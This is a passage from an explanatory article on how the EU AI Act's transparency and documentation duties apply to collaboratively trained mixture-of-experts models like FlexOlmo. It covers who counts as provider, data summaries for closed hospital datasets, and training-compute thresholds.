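- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training

Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk, but not from the others.

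The Act makes no exception for a provider that has never seen part of the data. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, when several organisations develop a model together, the provider will usually be the coordinator, so the hospital would not be a provider merely because it contributed an expert. The coordinator would have to describe the hospital's data from what the hospital tells it, and would answer to the Commission if the description was wrong.

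The public summary is easier. Under the Act's recitals, it should be broad in scope, not technically detailed, and protective of trade secrets. The Commission's template from July 2025 groups the data by source, such as public datasets, private datasets from third parties, web crawls and users. A closed set that never left its owner fits none of these exactly, because the provider never obtained it. The private third-party category is the closest, and a general description there would probably be enough. The hospital could supply a sentence about the type, language, period and amount of its notes. For a small clinic, even that might reveal something about its patients, so the owner should check the wording before the coordinator publishes it.

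The documentation for the authorities is more detailed and covers how the data was selected and how the provider looked for unsuitable sources and biases. A coordinator can meet this duty only if every owner has promised to keep such records and answer questions about them, even after withdrawing.

A private dataset could also fall outside these duties if the merged model took too little computation to count as general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than about 10²³ arithmetic operations. At roughly six operations per weight per token, FlexOlmo's public model took 4 × 10²² and its seven experts add about 2 × 10²², so the merged model stays below the threshold. The OLMo 2 checkpoint that Shi and colleagues used as a stronger starting point exceeds it, at about 1.7 × 10²³.

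Suppose an independent group adds seven experts to that stronger model. Under the guidelines, modifying a general-purpose model normally makes someone a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training seven experts would use about an eighth. On this reading, the original developer would have to summarise the public text, but nobody would have to publish anything about the seven closed sets. The guidelines don't bind the courts, however, and merging separately trained experts may not count as an ordinary modification, so a cautious group could publish a summary of the closed sets anyway.
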